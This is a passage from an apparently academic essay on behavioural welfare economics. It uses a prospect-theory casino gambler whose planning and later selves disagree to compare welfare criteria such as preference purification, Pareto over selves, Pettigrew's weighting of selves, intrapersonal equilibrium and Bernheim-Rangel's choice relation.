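Sugden's position is hardest to defend when someone asks for fewer opportunities. A sophisticated gambler stays at home unless something will hold them to the loss-exit strategy, so a hard limit can be worth having. Sugden's responsible person has no use for such a limit, but Heimer and colleagues' findings on binding plans suggest that real people do have a use for it. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's approach a step in the right direction but argues that it still draws too little on psychology.

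Sugden's criterion can also be met when businesses profit from their customers' inconsistency. In his 2004 model, rational traders compete to make money from consumers who are not rational, and the resulting economy satisfies the criterion. A casino that profits when gamblers abandon their plans could presumably satisfy it too. Anyone troubled by that probably wants a welfare criterion, which Sugden deliberately does not supply.

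### Where the separate choices lead

In the two-round game, the later self makes the better choice by their own weights whichever way the first coin falls. Together, though, those choices produce the gain-exit strategy, which the gambler, before entering, ranked below staying out. If each choice has authority, it seems strange that following them all should result in a strategy the gambler was unwilling to play at the start.

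Hedden (2013) discusses a family of such cases in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy*. One is the philosopher Derek Parfit's young Russian nobleman, a fervent leftist who will inherit $100,000 at 60 and knows he will be a fervent rightist by then. He can sign a contract now that commits $50,000 to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing ones. At each age he prefers to make the donation available to him then. But at both ages he would rather make neither donation than both, because they cancel out.

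Hedden argues that a series of decisions can turn out badly without any of them being irrational, because a person can only make the decision in front of them. Hedden compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The bad joint result doesn't show that either prisoner reasoned badly.

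The gambler's later self has a better defense than the nobleman. Both of the nobleman's selves regret the pair of donations, but a gambler who wins the first bet and goes home with 1 is glad they came. A gambler who loses wishes they had stayed at home, but so does anyone who has just lost a bet. Only the earlier self, looking at the evening as a whole, can object to the strategy.

Hedden also explains that people can end up with a bad series of decisions because they wrongly believed they would do what they had decided to do. This fits the naive gambler well, who enters expecting to follow the loss-exit strategy. With a correct forecast, the gambler would have stayed out and been better off by 0.371, as valued by the earlier self. So someone who gives authority to the person now choosing can still think that entering was a mistake, and can warn the gambler before they enter without overruling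 any choice they make later.

### A gambler who never stops

This defense is harder to sustain for longer games. Ebert and Strack (2015) prove in *Until the Bitter End* that a naive prospect-theory gambler with a rich enough choice of strategies never stops.

Suppose the casino in the example stays open indefinitely and offers even bets of 0.1. The gambler is 1 down and considers a new plan: keep playing until they are either 1.1 down or 0.9 up, then leave. Because the bets are fair, the plan gives them a 95% chance of finishing 1.1 down and a 5% chance of finishing 0.9 up. They value the plan at −0.899 and leaving immediately at −1.400, so they play.

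If the gambler loses the 0.1, they can make the same kind of plan again. It is now worth −1.004, against −1.533 for leaving, so they keep playing. They also keep playing if they win, because from 1 up, a plan with the same two distances is worth 1.192, against 1.000 for going home. In the two-round game this gambler took the money only because the casino had nothing left to offer except an even chance.

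Ebert and Strack show that this is general. If probability weighting is strong enough relative to loss aversion, then at any level of wealth the gambler prefers some small, fair bet with a low chance of a larger gain to not betting. With the 1992 weighting function and loss aversion of 2.25, the chance of the gain can be as high as 7.2%. In their main model wealth moves continuously, so the gambler can always create such a bet by planning to stop either just below their current wealth or well above it. When they reach either point, they make a new plan. The result holds for any reference point and any odds, however bad, and a gambler with limited money and unfavorable odds plays until they go bankrupt. In contrast, even an expected-utility maximizer with a strong taste for risk would refuse some sufficiently bad games.

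Barberis's five-round gambler stops because he soon has too few even bets left to combine into a long shot. Ebert and Strack changed the bet in that casino to a single number at roulette, with a one-in-37 chance of winning. A gambler with the 1992 parameters then never stops before closing time, however many rounds there are. Large, roughly even bets, such as blackjack at $10,000 a hand, are less likely to keep him playing until closing.

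Ebert and Strack's gambler compares leaving for certain with plans that involve no randomizing. In 2017 Vicky Henderson, David Hobson and Alex Tse let the gambler randomize as well, and found that this can bring back voluntary stopping. Even if some plan always beats leaving for certain, the best plan may include a chance of leaving now. The gambler's favorite plan may be to toss a coin, go home on heads and try for a long shot on tails. If they honor the toss, they will sometimes go home. But randomizing doesn't always make the gambler willing to stop. The gambler in Hu and colleagues' 20-round casino can toss coins too, and still never stops at a loss.

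Real people do leave casinos, so the prediction that gamblers never stop is mainly evidence against the model as a description of real behavior. Ebert and Strack call the model's predictions unrealistic and question both the probability weighting and the naivety that produce them. The prediction doesn't show that a helper who respected real gamblers' choices would have to watch them all go broke.

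But it does raise a problem for the later self's authority, because each decision to continue depends on a plan to stop soon. The second bet of the two-round game is the last, so −0.956 is the value of what will happen if the gambler takes it. In the longer game, −0.899 is the value of a plan they won't keep. If they knew they would go on until they had lost everything, they would leave. The later self in a long game is also an earlier self relative to the rounds still to come, and is as wrongly confident of keeping to the plan as the gambler was on arrival.

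A defender can reasonably reply that the person now choosing has authority over what they want, but can be mistaken about what they will do next. This limits the defender's position considerably. In most real gambling another bet follows, unless it is the last before closing time, so the decision to continue may depend on a mistaken prediction about later bets. A helper therefore can't simply infer the gambler's preference from that decision.

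### Hammond's other principle

A prospect-theory gambler can't rely on all of Hammond's theory. Besides the fresh start, Hammond assumes that his theory applies to every finite decision tree, and that a person's results depend only on which results were available, not on how the choices were arranged. He uses "consequentialism" only for this last principle, while Machina uses the word for the fresh start.

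The naive gambler makes a fresh start every time but breaks the last principle. If the casino let them choose a strategy at the door and carried it out for them, they would choose the loss-exit strategy. When they decide one bet at a time, they end up following the gain-exit strategy, even though the same results were available both times.

Together, Hammond's principles imply the independence axiom. If the arrangement of choices makes no difference, then, with the gambler's plan for a win held fixed, deciding at the door what to do after a loss must give the same result as deciding after the loss. If every choice is a fresh start, deciding after the loss must give the same result as being offered those options with no earlier gamble. So the gambler must rank leaving and playing on in the same order at the door as at the table, whatever would have followed a win. If we also assume that slight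 changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in behavior, the gambler has to maximize expected utility.

A defender of the later choice therefore has to keep the fresh start and drop the other principle. Machina, as Hammond reads him, does the reverse. Hammond gives no reason to prefer the defender's position to Machina's, since he wants to keep both principles and says that his argument relies by far the most on the one the defender drops.

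Hammond describes almost exactly this gambler's predicament in *Rationality in Economics*. Someone can take a safe option or enter a gamble that may lead to a further choice between A and B. They rank entering and later choosing A above the safe option, and the safe option above entering and later choosing B. When the time comes, they choose B. In the two-round game, the safe option is staying out, at 0, while A corresponds to the loss-exit strategy, at +0.023, and B to playing both rounds regardless, at −0.207. Hammond likens such a person to his potential addict. He thinks they would do better to take the safe option, and better still to find a way to bind themselves in advance so that their later self never gets to choose.

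## The case that both are distorted

Both of the gambler's selves give a 50% chance of a loss a weight of only 0.354. Anyone who thinks the weight should be 0.5 will suspect that uneven weighting has distorted both selves' preferences, and won't want to treat either self as the authority on what the gambler wants. They can instead try to work out what the gambler would prefer without the distortion, and use those corrected preferences as the welfare criterion. Infante and colleagues, who oppose this approach, call it preference purification.

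### The unconscious patient

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, turned the idea into a calculation. Their typical case is a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The doctor has the patient's answers to a survey of hypothetical choices, but those answers are inconsistent under expected utility theory. The three hold that expected utility is still the right standard for the decision, so they use prospect theory to estimate the patient's probability weighting and loss aversion, then remove their effects from the answers. The doctor picks the treatment with the highest expected utility according to the utility curve that remains.

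The correction can be large. A common survey question asks patients what chance of full health, with death as the alternative, would be as good as living in some impaired state for certain. If a patient answers 90%, the impaired state has a utility of 0.90 under expected utility theory, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1.

But the patient probably takes the impaired state as their reference point, so that full health is a gain and death is a loss. If U is the utility of the impaired state, the gain is 1 − U and the loss is U. The patient is indifferent when the two balance after weighting and loss aversion:

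w(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w(1 − p) × U

*Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) gives the utility of the impaired state as U = w(p) / [w(p) + λw(1 − p)], where p is the chance of the gain, w is the weight given to a probability, and λ is the degree of loss aversion. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, a 90% chance of the gain has a weight of 0.712, a 10% chance of the loss has a weight of 0.170, and λ is 2.25, so the utility is 0.65.

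Suppose an operation offers an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. The patient's own answer implies that they would refuse it, but the corrected utility implies that the doctor should operate. The patient might object strongly to this reasoning if they heard it.

Still, there is evidence for the correction. Besides asking about the chance, researchers can ask which certain outcome would be as good as a given gamble. Under expected utility, both questions should yield the same utilities, but the question about the chance yields systematically higher ones. In an experiment, the 2001 correction removed this discrepancy. Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2008) warn that uncorrected utilities lead to recommendations that are not in a person's best interests. But the experiment shows only that the correction separates the utility curve from probability weighting and loss aversion.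 It would do so just as well if the weighting were a stable taste that the patient would be sorry to lose.

The 2005 study measured how 65 economics students valued two health states, using five methods. Prospect theory improved on expected utility when the students compared a certain outcome with a risky one, but not when both options were risky. A gambler who is 1 down compares a certain loss with a risk, whereas loss-exit and gain-exit are both risky before the gambler starts. If gamblers were like these students, their later choice would need more correction than their ranking of the two strategies. This favors the plan only slightly, since the students were choosing between health states and seemed to overweight small probabilities less than people usually do.

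### What to remove

A helper who wants to correct the gambler's preferences must decide which parts of prospect theory are distortions. The table gives the results for the two-round game with fair bets.

| The helper removes | Loss-exit | Gain-exit | Best at the door | Best when 1 down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.023 | −0.371 | Loss-exit | Play on, against the plan |
| Loss aversion | +0.164 | −0.164 | Loss-exit | Play on, against the plan |
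| Weighting | −0.217 | −0.176 | Stay out | Play on |
| Weighting and loss aversion | −0.017 | +0.017 | Gain-exit | Play on |
| Weighting, loss aversion and curvature | 0 | 0 | No difference | No difference |

Removing the weighting alone ends the conflict between the selves. The verdict is then that the gambler should stay at home but play on after losing the first bet, as it is under the long-run criterion. After that loss, playing on has a value of −1.352 and leaving has a value of −1.400. The gap is 0.048, compared with 0.444 before the correction, so the weighting caused most of the gambler's eagerness to chase the loss, but the gambler would still play on without the weighting.

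If the helper removes only loss aversion, the plan looks better than before, but the gambler still breaks it. If the helper removes both distortions, as the 2001 method requires, the gambler should enter the casino and follow the gain-exit strategy, which they ranked last at the door. This is because the remaining curve still bends at the amount of money the gambler brought, so it favors taking a small gain and gambling to escape a loss.

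Many defenders of expected utility would object to that bend as well. They would use a utility function for total wealth, in which each extra dollar is worth a little less than the one before. A person with this function refuses every fair bet, so they should stay at home, and if they are already gambling, they should leave whether they are 1 up or 1 down. The friend who leads a loser away and congratulates a winner on leaving applies the same standard. It doesn't depend on the approval of either the planning self or the later self, and it agrees with the plan after a loss and with the later choice after a win.

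The helper could also judge by money alone, but the strategies differ in expected cost only when the odds are unfair. With a 46% chance of winning, each bet costs the gambler 0.08 of the stake on average. Loss-exit averages 1.46 bets and costs 0.117 of a stake, while gain-exit averages 1.54 bets and costs 0.123. On $10 bets, they differ by about six cents. This compares only what the strategies cost, since at those odds this gambler would value loss-exit at −0.026 and wouldn't enter. For someone already at the table, a second bet costs 0.08 on average whether they won or lost the first, so a helper who cares only about money would want them to leave either way.

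So whether a gambler who is 1 down should play on, should leave, or can do either depends on what the helper removes. The gambler's choices can't settle which removal is right, because we can infer from them how strongly the gambler weights probabilities, but not whether the gambler should.

### A mistake or a taste?

Barberis denies that overweighting rare outcomes is a false belief. He treats the weights as a way to model a common liking for gambles with a small chance of a large gain. If he is right, a helper who removes the weighting also removes part of what the gambler wants. Kahneman and Tversky, however, wrote in 1979 that such departures from expected utility must have consequences that are unacceptable by the standards of rational choice.

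Some methods of correcting for mistakes would change nothing for this gambler. Infante and colleagues describe one from the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, who infer a person's beliefs from their choices between gambles and correct only the false ones. Sports bettors, who tend to be too optimistic about their returns, might have false beliefs to correct. But the gambler in the example knows that the coin is fair, and would show it by treating bets on heads and tails as equally good.

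A person can know a probability and still respond to it badly. In *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, Frydman and Jin draw on efficient coding, a principle from neuroscience that people perceive more accurately the things they expect to encounter often. In their experiment, people's valuations of lotteries were more sensitive to the probabilities they expected to see often. If the weights a gambler gives to probabilities depend on which odds they are used to seeing, those weights look more like imprecise perception than a settled liking for long shots. This supports the case for correcting them but doesn't fully establish it, because many ordinary tastes also depend on what people are used to.

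*What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?* (Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt to measure how much of people's gambling is a mistake. It starts with sales of Mega Millions and Powerball, the two big American multi-state lotteries. When nobody wins the jackpot, the money rolls over to the next draw, so the jackpot's size varies more or less at random. Ticket sales rose over three times as much when the jackpot's expected value went up by $1 as they would have if the price had fallen by $1. Cautious buyers who weighted prizes by their actual odds would respond more to the price cut. Changes in the second prize had no detectable effect on sales.

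The results suggest strong probability weighting, but neither the 1992 formula nor two other standard formulas can reproduce them. The researchers estimate that buyers give the jackpot 221 times the weight its probability justifies. A helper who relied on the usual formula to correct for very long shots could therefore be badly wrong.

To find out how much of this demand came from mistakes, Lockwood and colleagues surveyed a nationally representative panel in 2020 and got 2,879 usable responses. They surveyed most of the same people again a year later. They asked about lottery spending and six possible sources of bias. Some questions tested financial knowledge and statistical reasoning, such as whether a fair coin's earlier tosses affect the next one. Others asked whether people thought they played the lottery too much, and how much they expected players to win back. The researchers also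 asked how much fun people found the lottery and whether they enjoyed thinking about winning, to separate those motives from the mistakes.

The researchers then predicted what each person would spend with perfect self-control, correct beliefs and the best scores in the sample. Total predicted spending was 43% lower than actual spending, or 47% lower after adjusting for the unreliability of people's answers. However, people thought on average that lotteries paid out 29% of their revenue in prizes, when the true figure is 60%, so correcting that belief alone would probably increase ticket sales.

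Lockwood and colleagues caution that the 43% is not a causal estimate. People who do badly on statistics questions may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure, and teaching them statistics might not change what they buy. The remaining 57% is whatever the measured biases don't account for, so it could include unmeasured biases as well as healthy preference. The respondents also reported much less spending than actual sales imply, though the researchers found no sign that these errors were related to the biases.

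Assuming the relationship is causal, the study estimates that bias explains about 30% of the gap between the weights people use and the true probabilities. It attributes the other 70% to legitimate motives, such as the pleasure of anticipation. This suggests a compromise in which the helper removes part of the weighting and leaves the rest.

Suppose, as an illustration, that the same 30% correction applied to the gambler in the two-round game. (There is no particular reason why it should, since the odds are about one in 300 million for a jackpot and one in four for winning two coin flips.) The weight of an even chance rises from 0.354 to 0.397, and the weight of a one-in-four chance falls from 0.268 to 0.263. Loss-exit is now worth −0.049, so the gambler should stay at home. But the two selves still disagree about the second bet, because loss-exit beats gain-exit, at −0.313, and a gambler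 who is 1 down still prefers to play on, at −1.075 against −1.400.

The helper needs to remove only about 10% of the weighting to make staying at home the best choice, but about 91% to make the earlier self agree with the later one about what to do after a loss. So someone can be fairly confident that the gambler should not have come, while accepting that most of the weighting is a taste. To settle in the same way whether the gambler should continue after a loss, they have to believe that almost none of the weighting is a taste.

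### Looking for the error

Infante and colleagues doubt that there is an error to remove. They consider people who care more about raising the chance of a large prize from 99% to 100% than from 10% to 11%. The 2001 method treats this as a mistake about probability, but people in such experiments have just been told the probabilities and would presumably state them correctly if asked. Judged against expected utility theory, they choose as if they held false beliefs, but Infante and colleagues argue that this doesn't show that their reasoning was faulty. Expected utility theory roughly approximates what people choose and was never a description of how they think.

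An inconsistency between two choices also doesn't show which one is wrong. In a well-known experiment that Infante and colleagues recount, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it typically valued it at $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Loss aversion explains the difference. It is hard to believe both prices are right, but there is no obvious reason to think either is the true one.

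They also object more broadly that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would show if psychological influences were removed. To test this, they imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Joe has a twin with the same feelings but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. Infante and colleagues think the twin's choice could also depend on the display. If his reasons for cake and for fruit don't settle the choice, he can take whichever is in front without breaking any rule of reasoning.

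The gambler could also have a twin like this, who would do the arithmetic instantly and have the willpower to carry out any plan. But arithmetic doesn't determine how attractive a one-in-four chance of winning 2 ought to be, and willpower doesn't help decide whether the plan is still worth following. The twin might therefore face the same conflict as the gambler, despite calculating more precisely.

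Defenders of correction can cite how Savage responded when his own answers broke the independence axiom. He rewrote the gambles as draws from a hundred numbered tickets, ignored the tickets that paid the same whichever gamble he chose, and asked which gamble he would prefer if one of the others were drawn. He then revised his original preference to fit the answer and felt that he had corrected an error. A gambler who reasoned like this at the door would ignore the possibility of winning the first bet, ask what they would want after losing it, and plan to keep playing if they lost. Infante and colleagues accept Savage's reflections as a personal matter, but see no reason why they should lead to the one correct answer. Machina's gambler, who weighs the whole evening, could reflect just as carefully and keep the original plan.

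The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a more modest kind of purification. He holds that preferences are usually good evidence of what makes a life go well, although satisfying them doesn't itself make it go well, and that analysts should try to remove known flaws from this evidence. In *On the Econ within* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. His version doesn't need every preference to have a corrected counterpart, but it still needs a way to tell flaws from tastes, which is missing in the gambler's case.

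*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers another way to do without the inner agent. It distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. A helper who relies on the structural kind can look for a coherent set of preferences without supposing that some hidden part of the gambler already holds it. This seems a good answer to the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't settle what the gambler wants, because more than one set of preferences is coherent. Someone who takes probabilities at face value has preferences that fit together over the evening, and so does someone who weights them unevenly and takes past risks into account, as Machina recommends. Yet after a loss, one would play on and the other would leave. The helper can rule out the second person's preferences only by making the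 independence axiom part of coherence, and the two sides were already arguing about that axiom.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* traces the difficulty to a choice between two principles. One requires that the preferences used to judge welfare stay the same across contexts, and the other leaves the consumer sovereign. The two can conflict in the gambler's case. Removing the weighting produces one consistent ranking for the whole evening, with staying at home at the top, but the earlier self wanted to play and would not recognize that ranking as their own.

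Infante and colleagues quote Bleichrodt and his co-authors conceding that even the existence of true underlying preferences is controversial, and defending their assumptions as "the best that we can think of" when someone has to decide using poor data. Infante and colleagues accept a version of this defense. They think a doctor can adjust a patient's answers to fit a usable model, a process they call regularization, as long as the doctor doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

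This defense suits an unconscious patient much better than a gambler. Bleichrodt and colleagues propose the formula for cases where nobody can go through the inconsistencies with the person. A helper can show the gambler what each strategy would bring over a hundred evenings. If the gambler says they had never thought of it that way and no longer want to play, there was a mistake to correct. If they look at the figures and still want their long shot, it becomes much harder to call the wish a distortion.

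## Giving every self a say

A helper who can't find an error in either of the gambler's selves might stop trying to decide which self is right. They could instead treat the selves as two people who disagree, and look for a choice that takes both into account. Economists and philosophers have long studied how groups should decide, so the helper could borrow their methods.

The two-round game has three selves to consult: the one before the first bet, the one who has won it, and the one who has lost it. In the table, each self values the strategies by its own weights, and the two later selves consider only outcomes that are still possible.

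| Strategy | Self at the door | Self who has won | Self who has lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss-exit | +0.023 | 0.683 | −1.400 |
| One bet, then leave | −0.141 | 1.000 | −1.400 |
| Play both rounds regardless | −0.207 | 0.683 | −0.956 |
| Gain-exit | −0.371 | 1.000 | −0.956 |
| Stay out | 0 | never exists | never exists |

### Changes nobody would object to

The Pareto criterion is the least controversial rule for groups. Applied to selves, it makes one strategy better than another if no self ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. Caliendo and Findley use a stricter version, in which every self must gain.

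The criterion can settle a good deal when the selves can benefit each other. Caliendo and Findley imagine someone with a fruit tree, who can eat each fruit at once or leave it until the next day. Suppose a ripe fruit is worth 2 and an unripe one 1, and the person values any future pleasure at 0.4 of a present one. They eat every fruit unripe, because 1 is more than 0.4 × 2, or 0.8. If the tree bears only one fruit, making them wait leaves that day's self worse off. Now suppose it bears two, on successive days. To the first day's self, eating both unripe is worth 1 + 0.4, or 1.4, while letting both ripen is worth 0.4 × (2 + 2), or 1.6. The second day's self also gains, because they get the ripe fruit the first self left. Every self therefore prefers to let both fruits ripen, although each would break that plan if they could do so alone.

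The gambler's selves can't make a bargain like this. The self at the door likes the loss-exit strategy best, so any change from it makes that self worse off. Gain-exit gives both later selves what they want, so any change from it hurts at least one of them. The other two strategies please one later self and disappoint the other. Satisfying the disappointed one would hurt the self at the door, and switching to loss-exit would hurt the satisfied one. None of the four strategies that involve entering is therefore better than another by the Pareto criterion, so the criterion can't guide a helper standing beside a gambler who is 1 down.

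Staying out is harder to compare, because the later selves exist only if the gambler enters. One option is to consult only the selves who exist under both of the strategies being compared. When one of those is staying out, only the self at the door counts, so loss-exit is better than staying out, which is better than gain-exit. But loss-exit isn't better than gain-exit, because all three selves exist under both strategies and the later two object. These rankings are intransitive, which makes the criterion a strange guide to what is good for someone.

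The helper could instead give the missing selves a value of 0, since a gambler who stays home wins and loses nothing. The self who has won is then glad to have come, while the self who has lost would rather have stayed home, so the criterion can't rank staying out either.

Naivety complicates the comparison further. Caliendo and Findley limit their analysis to people who foresee their own behavior, because welfare is hard to define for a naive self, who expects a different future from the one they get. The naive gambler at the door expects +0.023 but actually gets −0.371. The table uses what they actually get, but someone who thinks pleasant anticipation counts for something might not.

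### Adding up the gains and losses

If every option hurts one of the selves, the helper can compare how much each loses. The earlier self, at the door, is better off by 0.394 if the gambler follows the loss-exit plan rather than gain-exit. The later self is better off under gain-exit, by 0.444 after a loss and 0.317 after a win, which average 0.380 because a loss and a win are equally likely. If the helper weighs the earlier self and the later selves equally, the plan is better by 0.014. If the helper gives the later selves 4% more weight, gain-exit is better.

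The result is just as sensitive to the gambler's tastes. If the curvature of the value function is 0.94 instead of 0.95, a difference too small for anyone to measure in a gambler, the earlier self gains 0.385 from loss-exit and the later selves gain 0.386 from gain-exit, so equal weights favor gain-exit.

The helper must also decide how to calculate the sum after the first coin has landed. If the gambler has lost, playing on is better by 0.444 for the present self, and worse by 0.230 for the earlier self if the gambler would have played on after a win. At the door, the helper gave the present self's gain half weight because there was only an even chance that this self would exist. If the helper now gives it full weight, equal weights for the two selves clearly favor playing on, and the compromise is as dynamically inconsistent as the gambler. To avoid this, the helper must keep giving that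 gain half weight even though the present self now exists.

Staying out does much better when the selves' values are added together than under the Pareto criterion. If missing selves count as 0 and all selves have equal weight, staying out beats all four other strategies. The later selves value loss-exit at −0.358 on average, so the earlier self would need about sixteen times their weight to make entering worthwhile.

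Instead of adding up the selves' gains and losses, a helper might try to keep the largest sacrifice by any self as small as possible. Among the strategies that involve entering, this favors playing both rounds regardless, which leaves no self more than 0.317 worse off than under their favorite strategy. But a gambler who wins must then play on against their wishes, and one who loses may play on against the plan.

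### Where the weights could come from

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew gives the most detailed account of how to weigh selves against each other in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018). He came to the problem through a decade of trying to decide whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. He compares a person to a corporation with the present self as its chief executive, and argues that the present self should decide using a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves.

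In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between a police job and a conservation job. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but if she joined the police she would come to value police work at 10. If only her present and future selves count, she should join as long as her present self gets less than five-sevenths of the weight.

This calculation assumes that the present self's 5 and the future self's 10 are on the same scale. The gambler's sum needs a similar assumption. Multiplying all the later selves' values by 1.04 would change which strategy wins without changing any of those selves' choices.

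One proposed solution assigns 0 to each self's worst outcome and 1 to their best. Pettigrew objects that someone who kept imagining ever worse horrors would then value a lemon ice cream more and more. The rule also works badly for the gambler. If each self's scale runs from the worst to the best result still possible for them, the earlier self's gain from the plan shrinks to 0.085, while the later selves' average gain from gain-exit is 0.164. The later selves would have more influence simply because the first coin toss had ruled out some results.

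Pettigrew's own solution is to have people compare differences in value. Aneri might judge, for example, that police work has risen in value for her by as much as she prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla. The gambler has an easier task, because their feelings about money haven't changed since they arrived. The table therefore gives a certain win of 1 the same value for all three selves, which seems reasonable.

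The weights are harder to justify. Pettigrew finds almost no rational constraints on them but suggests some considerations. One, which he takes from Parfit, is that people can give more weight to selves with whom they share more memories, beliefs and values. The gambler's selves are minutes apart and share nearly everything, so this supports roughly equal weights, which isn't precise enough when 4% decides the matter. Pettigrew also argues that people owe some weight to past selves who made sacrifices for them, such as a student who gave up evenings out so that a later self could choose a career freely. But the gambler at the door placed a bet because they wanted to and sacrificed nothing for the later self.

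A person might also favor whichever self is making the decision. With a small bias of this kind, the gambler favors the plan at the door and the second bet at the table, so the original conflict returns. Pettigrew denies that such changes of mind are irrational, even when they cost money, as when someone buys a theatre ticket in the morning and pays to swap it in the afternoon. He also thinks that requiring people to give all their selves equal weight at all times would alienate them from their own decisions.

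Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that so much freedom leaves the theory with little practical guidance. One of Pettigrew's characters, Fernando, can commit part of his pension to charity, although he knows he will later want to spend the money differently. Whether he should depends on the weights, which the theory lets him choose. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who is selfish now and will be generous later. Pettigrew's reasons for favoring the present self would support her selfish choice, but it seems at least as reasonable to give more weight to the better values. A helper with views about gambling could easily choose weights to match them.

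Pettigrew would object to the gambler's sum on other grounds. It combines the selves' overall verdicts, and he thinks we should combine the reasons behind them. In his example, Maura and Noni are considering a film called *Washington*. Maura is 75% sure that it is a biopic, and would value a biopic at 3 and a political drama at −5. Noni is 75% sure that it is a political drama, and her values are the reverse of Maura's. Each expects a value of 1 from going, against 0 for staying home, so they agree to go. But their average value for the film is −1 whichever kind it is. They agree only because they disagree about both what kind of film it is and which kind they like. The example is also a reason for caution about the Pareto criterion, which implies that they should go.

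When the selves' reasons are combined, the weight given to each self makes no difference in the gambler's case. All three selves value each final amount of money identically, so any weighted average of their utilities gives the same numbers. Pettigrew's main theory then applies expected utility, using the probabilities unweighted. It implies that the gambler should stay home, but should play on if already 1 down. Removing the gambler's probability weighting gives the same result.

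Pettigrew leaves open how to handle selves who are sensitive to risk in other ways, though he leans towards combining their attitudes to risk separately as well. The gambler's selves share the same attitudes to risk, so averaging them leaves those attitudes unchanged. If we then apply prospect theory from wherever the gambler now stands, the gambler still plans to leave after a loss and then plays on. The gambler's values stay the same while the odds change, whereas Pettigrew designed his account for people whose values change and later drew on it to judge nudges that change people's values.

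### A strategy no self wants to leave

The selves could also settle the matter as players in a game, each making the best choice given what the others will do. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) surveys work on this idea, called intrapersonal equilibrium. A strategy is an equilibrium if no self, at any point the person could reach, has a reason to depart from it, provided that all later selves follow it.

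In a game with a last round, we can find the equilibrium by backward induction, which means settling the last decision first and taking it as given in the one before. A sophisticated gambler reasons this way when they decide to stay at home. In equilibrium, the gambler stays out, but if they did enter, they would stop after a win and play on after a loss. Loss-exit isn't an equilibrium, because the self who has won and the self who has lost would both abandon it.

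In Hu and Zhou's general version, naive and sophisticated people make the same choice at the last decision, because there is no later self to misjudge, and can differ only in earlier decisions. In the two-round game, self-awareness can keep the gambler out of the casino, but it gives a gambler who has already lost 1 no reason to leave.

In equilibrium, the earlier self gives up a plan worth only 0.023 and avoids an evening worth −0.371. This is a compromise of a kind, but the earlier self is just working around later choices they can't control. The selves haven't negotiated, and nobody has weighed their interests. Equilibrium is therefore a good prediction of what a self-aware person will do if they can't commit themselves in advance, but it doesn't show that the result is good for them. The owner of the fruit tree is in equilibrium when they eat both fruits unripe, even though every one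 of their selves would prefer the alternative.

He and Zhou doubt that we can rank the naive person, the sophisticated person and the person who can commit to a plan, because there is no common criterion for comparing them. They point out that self-awareness can even make someone worse off in the long run, citing O'Donoghue and Rabin's work on people with present bias.

Suppose someone has a bottle of wine that is worth 10 today, 16 tomorrow and 26 the day after, and counts future pleasures at 0.6 of present ones. The naive person waits today, expecting to hold out for the 26, which now feels like 15.6. Tomorrow they give in and drink it for 16. The sophisticated person foresees this. Waiting would get them 16 tomorrow, which now feels like 9.6, so they drink the wine today for 10.

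He and Zhou's doubt is justified in the casino example. The self at the door ranks commitment first, then self-awareness, then naivety. But both later selves do better when the gambler is naive than when bound to the plan, and neither exists when a self-aware gambler stays home. The fruit tree example is a partial exception. All the selves agree that commitment is better than the equilibrium, so we can sometimes rank two of the types without choosing between selves.

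A helper's presence also changes the equilibrium. If the helper can hold the gambler to the plan after a win as well as after a loss, the gambler's best choice at the door is to enter and follow the loss-exit strategy; otherwise, it is to stay out. The equilibrium therefore depends on what the helper is able and willing to enforce, and it can't be used to decide whether the helper should enforce the plan.

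## Counting only choices that are never contradicted

A helper who consults several selves has to decide how much weight to give each self's opinion. The economists Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, avoid that problem by treating the chooser as one person and considering only that person's choices. The helper should respect a choice if the person makes it whenever and however they face the decision, but if their choices conflict, the helper should admit that those choices don't settle what is better for them.

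### The unambiguous choice relation

Bernheim and Rangel describe a choice situation as a set of options together with a frame, such as the order of a menu or the moment of choosing. An option x is "unambiguously chosen" over y if the person never chooses y when x is also available. By this rule, someone who never takes a pear when there is an apple in the bowl is better off with an apple. If they take the pear when it is at the front of the counter, the rule ranks neither fruit above the other.

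The rule would be useless if it could rank options in a circle, with a better than b, b better than c and c better than a. Bernheim and Rangel exclude this by assuming that for every finite set of options, the situations that count include at least one where the person chooses from that set, and that the person always chooses something. Suppose there were a circle and the person were offered all three options. They couldn't choose b because a is there, c because b is there, or a because c is there. They would have to choose nothing, which would violate the second assumption.

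The first assumption matters because people's choices between pairs can run in a circle. Someone might choose a over b, b over c and c over a, but take a when offered all three. That last choice breaks the circle because it contradicts their choice of c over a. The rule then ranks a above b and b above c, but doesn't rank a against c.

The rule also never overrules a choice. If a person would choose an option from some set, in a situation that counts, then nothing else in the set is unambiguously better. Other rules share this property, including one that never ranks anything, but Bernheim and Rangel prove that theirs makes every comparison that any of the others makes. If a rival rule ranks x above y and theirs doesn't, the person must sometimes choose y when x is available, and the rival rule overrules that choice. A helper who wants a fuller ranking must therefore overrule some choices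 or stop counting them.

### Waiting for the wine

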